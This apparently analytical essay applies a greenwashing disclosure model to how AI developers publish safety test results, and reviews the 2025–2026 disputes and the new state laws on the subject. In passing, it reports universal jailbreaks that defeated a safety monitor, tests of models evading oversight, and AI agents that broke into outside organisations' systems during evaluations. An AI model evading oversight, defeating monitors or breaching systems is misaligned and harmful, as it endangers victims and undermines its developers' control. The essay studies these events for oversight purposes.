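In other cases the developer publishes a result that doesn't support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, written in 2025 by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, makes this complaint. It argues that developers often reported strong performance on tests of dangerous capabilities without explaining how the model could still be safe, and that weak testing could make models look less capable than they were. The fault in these cases is in the method or the reasoning. A developer might choose a weak method on purpose, but that would be a different kind of deception from hiding a result.

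A suitable test can also measure something narrower than readers assume. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro for deceptive behaviour measured whether the model could evade oversight, and the institute noted that they didn't measure whether it tended to. Readers could see this limitation because Google DeepMind published the details. If a developer reported only that its model "passed our deception tests", readers would have to guess what the tests measured.

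### What audit cards would add

Before the agent study, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) had proposed a partial remedy in *Audit Cards*. They warned that even rigorous tests can mislead if developers report them selectively, citing Marquis and colleagues (2016) among others. They suggested that every test report come with an audit card, either as a separate document or as part of a system card.

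The card would justify the choice of method and state its assumptions and limitations. It would also record who ran the test, what it covered, how it worked, what access and resources the testers had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 against this template, giving each item 2 points for a full account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The average was 0.86. Reports usually described what the test covered (1.25) and how it worked (1.15), but gave little information about the testers' access and resources (0.35) and almost none about who chose and paid them (0.15). The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was, so a report that disclosed the lack of any outside review, and explained it, would get full marks for that item.

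The information on access matters because a dangerous model is more likely to pass a weak test. Suppose half of all models have some dangerous capability. A thorough test detects it in 90% of those models and a quick test in 30%, and neither gives false positives. A model that passes the thorough test has a 91% chance of lacking the capability, but one that passes the quick test has only a 59% chance. A reader can't tell which figure applies without knowing how long the testers had and whether they could switch off the model's safeguards.

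Audit cards would therefore help most with poor methods. They would also help identify untested properties if developers described the limits of each test honestly. They would do less to expose known failures, because a developer that withholds a test can withhold its audit card too. Exposing those failures would require developers to register each test with someone outside the company before running it. If a registered test was missing from the system card, readers would know that the developer had probably seen the result. They would also have reason to believe that a developer had no results to hide about a property if it had registered no test of it.

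### Applying the model to AI developers

Each of the five quantities in Lyon and Maxwell's model has a rough counterpart for AI developers. Nobody has measured these counterparts, and the evidence in the table is only a possible starting point.

| Quantity | Meaning for an AI developer | Available evidence | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | How likely outsiders think it is, before seeing a result, that a model is safe in some respect | Reward hacking ranges from 0.8% to 62.8% across models (iAfrica) | These are results, not expectations, and there is no agreed pass mark |
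| θ | The chance that the developer has tested that property by the time it publishes | Four of 13 companies published risk tests at release (Wan and colleagues) | Developers may have run tests they didn't publish |
| α | The chance that outsiders find a hidden failure, show that the developer knew, and make it pay | Limited access makes outside checks harder (Help Net Security) | Nobody knows how many failures stay hidden |
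| P | What exposure costs the developer in customers, staff, investment or reputation | Poor grades attract press coverage (WBUR) | Coverage isn't a measure of loss |
| u − d | How much more the developer is worth after a good result than after a bad one | Risk results may lead to lawsuits (Wan and colleagues) | No estimate in money |

Readers can't use published documents to separate r, the share of properties that developers test, from θ, the share that are safe. If developers report every success and hide every failure, they publish good results for a share rθ of all properties. If that share is 30%, they may have tested everything and found 70% of the properties unsafe, or they may have tested only 30% of the properties when all of them are safe. The first case would be much more serious, but the system cards would look the same.

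The distinction also affects how developers should respond to pressure. In a hypothetical example, the public expects two developers' models to be safe on 80% of properties. When they publish, the first developer has results for 90% of the properties and the second for 20%. If a developer says nothing about a property, a reader who expects it to hide failures would put the chance that the property is safe at 29% for the first developer and 76% for the second. In the two-activity model, the first is an informed brown and the second an uninformed green. A strong enough threat would push the first towards full disclosure but silence the second. A large laboratory with a long system card may resemble the first, and the maker of a little-tested browser agent the second, but this is a guess without figures for r and θ.

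The probability α may be changing fastest. An outsider who wants to know what a developer knew needs internal records or a witness. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which makes witnesses harder to find. By contrast, Zvi reports in his weekly newsletter, *AI #197*, that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 for developers to hire outside safety auditors.

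P and u − d may also become easier to estimate. Lyon and Maxwell assume that managers care about the share price, which suited Google and Meta better than private companies such as Anthropic. But Zvi mentions Anthropic's stock-market listing in *AI #195*. With that listing, researchers could now measure how Anthropic's share price responds to a bad safety result or an outside accusation, as Brendel and colleagues did for environmental claims.

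### Where the fit is poor

In the greenwashing model, readers can verify whatever a firm publishes, but they usually can't verify AI test results. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM had released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score might partly reflect answers the AI had already seen. If readers can't check a good result, a developer can't prove that a safe AI is safe, and the unraveling argument fails even for fully informed developers. Developers can also lie about their results, which the greenwashing model rules out.

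Developers also choose what to test and how thoroughly, whereas θ in the model is fixed. Matthews and Postlewaite showed that a seller may prefer not to test if it has to disclose the result. An AI developer can also run a quick test that is likely to miss the problem. It can then report a success it believes in, and an audit of its files would find no hidden failure. Heavier punishment for withholding results might therefore lead developers to run worse tests instead of publishing fuller system cards.

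Failing a safety test may not be bad for business. A model that can find and exploit software flaws fails such a test, but the result also shows customers and investors that the model is very capable. If they value the capability more than they fear the danger, d could exceed u for that property, and the developer would want to publish a result that a campaigner expects it to hide. The deregulated utilities that Kim and Lyon studied had a similar reason to understate their emissions cuts.

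Finally, two activities are far too few to represent what an AI developer tests. If a developer's models are safe in 80% of respects and it knows 90% of the results, it has a 26% chance of knowing about both a success and a failure when there are two independent properties to report. With ten properties, the chance is 86%. A developer that tests widely will almost always have some failure it could leave out of its system card.

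## How AI developers responded when outsiders checked (2025 and 2026)

An index score shows what a developer had published by a certain date, but not how the developer reacts when someone points out a gap. Several public disputes since spring 2025 give some evidence of how developers react. In each one, reporters or campaigners questioned a developer about a particular model or document.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

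Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with three promises Google had made. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major new models, including safety test results. It accepted a similar G7 code that October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also ask companies to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help assess a model's risks. All three promises were voluntary, so critics could threaten Google only with embarrassment and the prospect of new laws.

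Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the production launch, TIME later reported. Days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

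The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had a short section on safety and, according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, didn't mention outside testing. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have decided to hold back the results until the full launch. In Dye's terms, even Bankston, who reads such documents as part of his job, couldn't tell whether Google was uninformed or withholding what it knew.

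Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. These found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvement in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. A longer report followed in late June.

The results Google had held back were fairly reassuring. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm has no reason to delay good news, so the delay looks more like a company prioritizing its launch over paperwork than like greenwashing.

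On 29 August 2025, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the letter demanded that Google define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester along with the dates of the tests.

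The letter prompted Google to tell TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and with outside experts including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute received the model only after its public release. Google had not given reporters this information in April.

Google's prepared statement gave a better impression. It said that "as part of our development process" its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Most readers would take this to mean that the institute had tested the model before its public release. Nolan's report included the statement but not the date of the institute's access. Of everything Google said about the model, this statement comes closest to greenwashing in the strict sense, because it was true but left out a less flattering detail that Google knew.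 A reporter got that detail by asking one more question.

It is harder to tell whether Google broke its word. PauseAI argues that Google clearly violated its promise to explain governments' role, because it didn't answer direct questions about it. That seems right for April to August. The charge that Google published late is weaker, because the pledges that the campaigners and reporters quote set no deadline. The letter also demands a timetable, which suggests that there wasn't one already.

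PauseAI could have targeted other companies. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, told TIME that the group was worried about other companies too and had picked Google because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is in London. Lyon and Maxwell recommended a different criterion, advising activists to choose targets that probably have bad results and know it.

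### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a safety framework

In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of ignoring one of its own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The framework requires safeguards against customers misusing such a model. If OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model working against its developer's intentions.

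On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as High in cybersecurity. In its announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised "our most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also says that the company was activating the safeguards that go with the High level.

OpenAI is less confident in a later passage, where it says that its monitoring of internal use checks the model's actions only afterwards and would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment. According to a note, the framework's wording is "ambiguous", and OpenAI had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of steps without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this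 ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it.

On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies follow their own policies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. California's SB 53 had made such frameworks binding in January, so OpenAI faced possible fines as well as bad publicity. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

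The framework's wording partly supports both sides. Its table lists risks in one column and the safeguards they require in another. The risk column covers models that could evade OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguard column requires protection against misalignment but doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI reads the safeguard as a response to the risk listed beside it, which would make it apply only when that risk exists. This reading is possible, but the critics' is stronger. If OpenAI wanted the requirement to depend on long-range autonomy, it should have said so in the requirement. It also couldn't properly test whether a model had that autonomy.

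Apart from this dispute, the system card is unusually frank about failures. OpenAI hired outside testers to attack the monitor that blocks dangerous answers. They found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeated the monitor on all six sample requests, and 132 confirmed cases that it should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

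This is close to full disclosure, which in the 2011 model protects a firm from the activist. But the Midas Project could make its case largely because OpenAI had admitted that its monitoring fell short and that it had no good test of autonomy. A shorter system card would have given critics less to quote. If developers' lawyers conclude the same, they will cut such admissions, and scrutiny will have made system cards worse.

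The fines were too small to matter much. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. In Brendel and colleagues' study of campaigners' allegations, the average company lost 0.34% of its value. The same percentage loss would cost OpenAI about $2.5 billion, about 2,500 times the maximum fine for one violation. Nobody knows whether OpenAI lost any value this way, but a developer that compared the two amounts would worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

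### Did the Deep Think update need new tests?

A week after the OpenAI release, on 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". (The comparison flatters the update somewhat, since a mode that thinks for longer should score higher even without a better model underneath.)

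The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, so that for a week the public was using a model whose evaluations Google had not published. The inference is plausible, but Gallagher doesn't report that Google confirmed it.

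Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has a separate entry for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but not for the updated Deep Think. Readers got the conclusion of the extra tests but no results they could check. Still, the second question produced a little more information than the first.

The same list shows that Google's timing improved. It dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card 19 February 2026. Since the list gives the date of each card's latest update, the card must have been public by the day of the model's release. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card had taken 22 days. The open letter may have helped, but Nolan (2026) points out in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the European Union's requirement that leading developers adopt safety policies took effect in August 2025, the month of the letter.

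### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Later in February, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The old policy made "if-then" commitments that if a model reached a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic would have certain safeguards in place or pause. The new version drops the commitment to pause when the safeguards aren't ready. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments".

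Nobody had caught Anthropic breaking the old rule. Gallagher reports two reasons its staff gave for the change. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He thought this pressure was real, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under it.

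Kaplan's reason is the familiar one about races, but Karnofsky's bears directly on disclosure. In the greenwashing model, if an expected penalty of 20 is just enough to make a firm admit a failure, and the admission also forces a pause that costs the firm 50, the penalty has to rise to 70 to have the same effect. A strict rule about what must follow a bad result therefore discourages a firm from reporting one, or from looking for one. On this argument, a developer without a pause pledge could be more candid about what its models can do.

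The argument is serious, but it comes from the company that benefits from it, and it would also count against almost any rule that attaches consequences to a test. The new policy also gives readers less reason to care about the candour, because news that a model has crossed a threshold no longer means that Anthropic will add safeguards or stop, as it did under the old policy.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, which the new policy relies on. Readers may therefore learn more from Anthropic than before but be able to hold it to less. Gallagher also complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to satisfy California's law, leaving the detailed commitments in the voluntary policy, where no regulator could enforce them.

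The 2011 model does not cover a pledge that a firm openly rewrites. The firm in that model reports past outcomes that it can prove, whereas a pledge concerns future behaviour. An audit would also find no concealed failure, because Anthropic announced the change itself.

Pressure from outsiders can still affect promises much as it affects disclosure. Suppose a pledge to pause gains a developer 10 units of goodwill, and there is a 30% chance that the developer will later want to break it. If critics can impose a penalty of 20 units for a broken pledge, the expected loss is 6 and the pledge is worth making. If they can impose 50, the expected loss is 15, and the developer does better to promise nothing. Critics who punish broken promises but not missing ones may therefore lead developers to promise less. Neither Karnofsky nor Kaplan gave fear of critics as a reason, so this is at most a contributing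 cause in Anthropic's case.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

Until July 2026 the disputes were about documents. They then turned to real attacks that AI agents had carried out during tests against organisations other than their developers.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly that week. The admission was very damaging, but OpenAI had little prospect of keeping its role quiet because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

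On 25 July Nolan reported that several AI safety experts thought the models had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework. The company had said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer questions about this, but it called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after its review. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition of Critical on a plain reading, but he conceded that the definition was vague enough to argue about.

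Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, had reportedly worked alone for days. Their behaviour shows how quickly the exemption went out of date, but OpenAI may still have been right about the older model.

OpenAI published the promised report on 26 August. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports the same day. Of these episodes, this one is the closest to the audit in Lyon and Maxwell's model, because METR examined how the agents had behaved and reasoned during the incident. However, OpenAI let the investigators in, whereas the activist in the model can audit a firm without its permission.

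Meanwhile, other developers had acknowledged incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Its disclosure followed OpenAI's, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches involved three organisations and that the evaluations went back to April. Meta disclosed an incident in August, and Google confirmed one after a press report.

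That summer OpenAI also made a disclosure about Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before and gave transparency as its reason for disclosing it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September.

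In the 2011 model, a firm that knows only of a failure keeps quiet. OpenAI disclosed a failure within a day, and it's hard to see how outsiders could have found it by then. Two weeks earlier, the company had declined to say whether the Hugging Face models were Critical. It may have become more open under pressure, or it may have feared a second incident that it would have to explain afterwards. It may also not have seen the news as wholly bad, since evidence of a dangerous capability can help sell a model.

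### A comparison with the Exxon Valdez

Patten found that oil companies roughly doubled their environmental reporting after the Exxon Valdez spill, although most had no part in it. The summer of 2026 looks similar in that companies made disclosures after a competitor's disaster.

The AI evidence is better than Patten's in one way, because Anthropic and Meta reported specific failures, while Patten measured only how much firms reported. These admissions also make any other developer's silence look more suspicious.

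In other ways the evidence is much worse than Patten's. Patten could compare a whole group of companies before and after the spill, while this comparison has four developers and no count of what they would normally have disclosed. The other oil companies also learned nothing about their own tankers from the spill, whereas OpenAI's announcement gave every AI developer a reason to search its records for something similar. If Anthropic first learned of the April breaches in such a search, then the Hugging Face incident increased its knowledge (θ in the model), and its willingness to disclose may not have changed.

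When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may notice and complain, whereas nobody outside the developer will notice a failed safety test that stays in its files. Break-ins may therefore be likely enough to come to light that it makes sense for a developer to admit them early, even if its other problems are unlikely to be exposed.

### Four kinds of response

The table sorts the responses by what the developer did at the time. The same company often appears in more than one row.

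| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure | Google's 17-page document on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later its list of testers; OpenAI's Hugging Face report and its warning about Astra; Anthropic's and Meta's incident disclosures |
| Continued partial disclosure | Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro; its statement that Deep Think had passed further tests |
| Silence | OpenAI's decision not to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1; its refusal to say in July whether the Hugging Face models were Critical; xAI on Grok 4, at least until late August 2025 |
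| Weakened promise | Anthropic's pause pledge; OpenAI's narrower reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex; xAI's exemption for Grok Code Fast 1 |

Google's confirmation of an incident after a press report doesn't fit any of the rows well, because the incident was already public by then.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan observe that OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety tests had found some risk, though not enough to prevent its release. OpenAI published a safety report on o3 and o4-mini that same week, so it had not stopped publishing them in general.

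In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

"Silence" in the table also exposes a developer to more criticism than it does in the 2011 model, where the activist leaves silent firms alone. Critics attacked Google for a missing model card, and OpenAI and xAI for missing reports. That should matter a good deal to the model's prediction that some firms will retreat into silence. An AI developer that publishes nothing about a prominent model still gets criticized, although it avoids being quoted against itself, as OpenAI was in February.

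### Competition, deadlines and leaks

Causes other than outside pressure could have produced many of its apparent successes in the first row of the table and many of its apparent failures in the last.

Competition is the obvious explanation for the weakened promises, and Kaplan gave it himself. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI had also loosened its framework ten months earlier, in April 2025, so that it could consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Competition could also explain late reports. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first. If that pressure delayed Google's model card, the card would have been late whether or not Google expected anyone to check.

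Legal deadlines could explain some of the fuller disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. A company that has to write such a document for a regulator anyway loses little by publishing it and would have done so without pressure from campaigners. But campaigners may have helped bring about the laws, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of legal deadlines and campaigning.

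For the incidents, leaks and disclosures by victims matter most. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI did, and the press had a story before Google confirmed it. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour if nobody outside the company was about to reveal the breaches, but outsiders can't easily check this. The companies' own explanations are also weak evidence. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI told reporters in August it was rewriting its framework as part of a general tightening of standards and not solely because of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI would have had reason to say this whether or not it was true.

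The cases also come from a biased sample. Reporters and watchdogs write about missing documents and rules that a company seems to have broken. They rarely write about a model card that a developer published on time because its legal department was worried about their scrutiny, though that would be the clearest success for outside pressure. They also can't write about failures that a developer has hidden from them.

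These responses don't show whether any developer is an informed brown or an uninformed green. OpenAI gave a full account of its jailbreaks in February, wouldn't answer a direct question in July and volunteered bad news in August. The greenwashing model could explain these changes only if the public's expectations, the company's knowledge or the expected penalty had also changed between responses, and nobody measured any of them.

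Anthropic announced in July that its models had breached real systems in evaluations that went back to April. The most useful missing fact is when its staff found out, which can't be inferred from the announcement. If they found out in late July, they reported the breaches almost at once. If they had known since the spring, Anthropic kept quiet for about three months and spoke only after OpenAI had.

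## Legal duties to publish and outside auditors for AI (2025 and 2026)

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three laws require developers to publish safety documents, so a developer can no longer avoid penalties by publishing nothing, as a firm can in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

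### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report.

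The transparency report requirement penalizes developers for staying silent. For models it covers, the act would not allow a delay like Google's in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Calling a release "experimental", as Google did, probably wouldn't exempt it, because the act exempts only releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

The act is weaker on updates. A developer must publish a new report when it has "substantially modified" a model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. The argument over whether Google's Deep Think update needed new evaluations could therefore happen again under the act.

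SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a developer is following its framework. A true statement can mislead, so the ban can cover greenwashing in the strict sense. It doesn't apply to statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. To decide whether this exception applies, the state has to find out what the developer knew at the time, as the activist does in the 2011 model.

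A developer may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or the public, but it must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Unlike silence in Dye's model, a visible redaction shows that the developer has something to withhold, and an investigator can check the original to see what it was. However, the act requires only summaries, and a developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without marking a redaction.

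The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that faces it. In the earlier example, firm B reported every mixed record in full only if it lost about 64% of the difference in value between a success and a failure by staying silent, and about 90% by greenwashing. A single $1 million fine, imposed every time, would lead to full reporting only if a good result was worth no more than about $1.1 million more than a bad one, and a major model release is surely worth far more than that. The act may affect P more by letting critics accuse a developer of breaking the law, which sounds worse than breaking a promise.

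Only the attorney general can seek the fine, and only by suing, so a penalty would probably become public. An investigation, including any into the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, might stay private.

### Reports that go only to the state

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a realised catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

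If the break-ins of summer 2026 hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, only the fourth category could apply to them. The act may therefore not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report them, in which case the companies would deserve more credit for their public statements.

Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year. Customers and investors won't learn which developer had an incident, so the reporting duty does little to change what they infer from a developer's silence.

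The act also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Nor may it retaliate if they do, and they can sue if it does, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The new protection doesn't cover telling a reporter or a campaign group, so it raises the state's chance of proving what a developer knew more than it raises an activist's.

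### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendment replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53. The final act covers the same models as SB 53, whereas the original covered only those that had also cost more than $100 million to train.

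Companies that only build products on other developers' models have no duties under the New York law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's definition also excludes them because it covers only those who train a frontier model. Both laws therefore leave out many makers of AI agents, a group in which the AI Agent Index found some of the largest gaps in safety information.

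Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as generally similar to the other two, except that it requires an independent audit. The law also differs on incident reporting. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This makes it much harder for a developer to argue, as it might under California's rule, that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating.

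Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee. California's SB 53 already contains almost the same requirement, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the Illinois rule goes beyond California's protections. Illinois does differ from New York, whose RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

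An earlier version of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, kept California's $1 million limit on fines for a first violation and raised it to $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is tiny for a company with billions in revenue.

### Who picks the Illinois auditor, and who reads the report

A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's publication duties, followed its own framework and avoided misleading statements. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for these checks, including unredacted versions of what the developer published.

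This is closer to Lyon and Maxwell's audit than anything the indices or campaigners can do, because the auditor can compare a system card with the test results behind it. If the auditor does that well, α will rise sharply for failures that the developer has recorded.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the act sets no minimum term, so a developer could replace a strict auditor after a year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the client some reason to be lenient. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

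Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act still lets the developer redact it, and they have no clear right to demand an unredacted copy. The legislature evidently expected officials to hold one sometimes, because one clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests.

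The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and explain how the auditor worked. But the audit covers compliance with the act and doesn't require the auditor to test the model, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

### Voluntary auditors and the European Union

One of two voluntary steps towards outside checks in September 2026 was embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and watch its testing as it happens. They could notice a failed test that the developer leaves out of its system card, which readers of the card can't do. According to Zvi, OpenAI was allowing them in some form. They would raise α only if they could see the tests that matter and tell someone outside what they found. A developer can also ask them to leave without replacing them, whereas a developer in Illinois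 that dismisses its auditor must hire another.

The other step was a voluntary White House accord. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that it gives developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors and, as in Illinois, lets them choose the auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, a developer that ignores it risks bad publicity but no fine. It could matter more if its terms became official federal guidance. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules or guidance in place of its own requirements, but only if they require substantially equivalent independent audits.

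The European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts that it, rather than the developer, appoints. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for one violation. These powers raise both α and P.

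| Rule | What it changes in the 2011 model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release (California, Illinois) | Adds a penalty for silence | Covers only assessments made under the developer's own framework |
| Ban on misleading statements (California, Illinois) | Raises P for half-truths | The fine is small |
| Keeping unredacted originals (California, Illinois) | Raises α | A summary can omit a result without a redaction |
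| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Raises α | Doesn't cover telling reporters or campaigners |
| Annual audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Raises α | The developer hires the auditor and redacts the report |
| Published framework (California, Illinois from 2028) | May raise θ, by committing the developer to tests | The developer chooses the tests and thresholds |
| Evaluations and fines (EU) | Raises α and P | The Commission has to choose to use its powers |

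### Announcing how much an auditor will check

In the 2011 model, α is a fixed number. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) let the auditor choose how thoroughly to inspect, and they ask whether it should announce its choice. They study machine unlearning, the removal of the influence of someone's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

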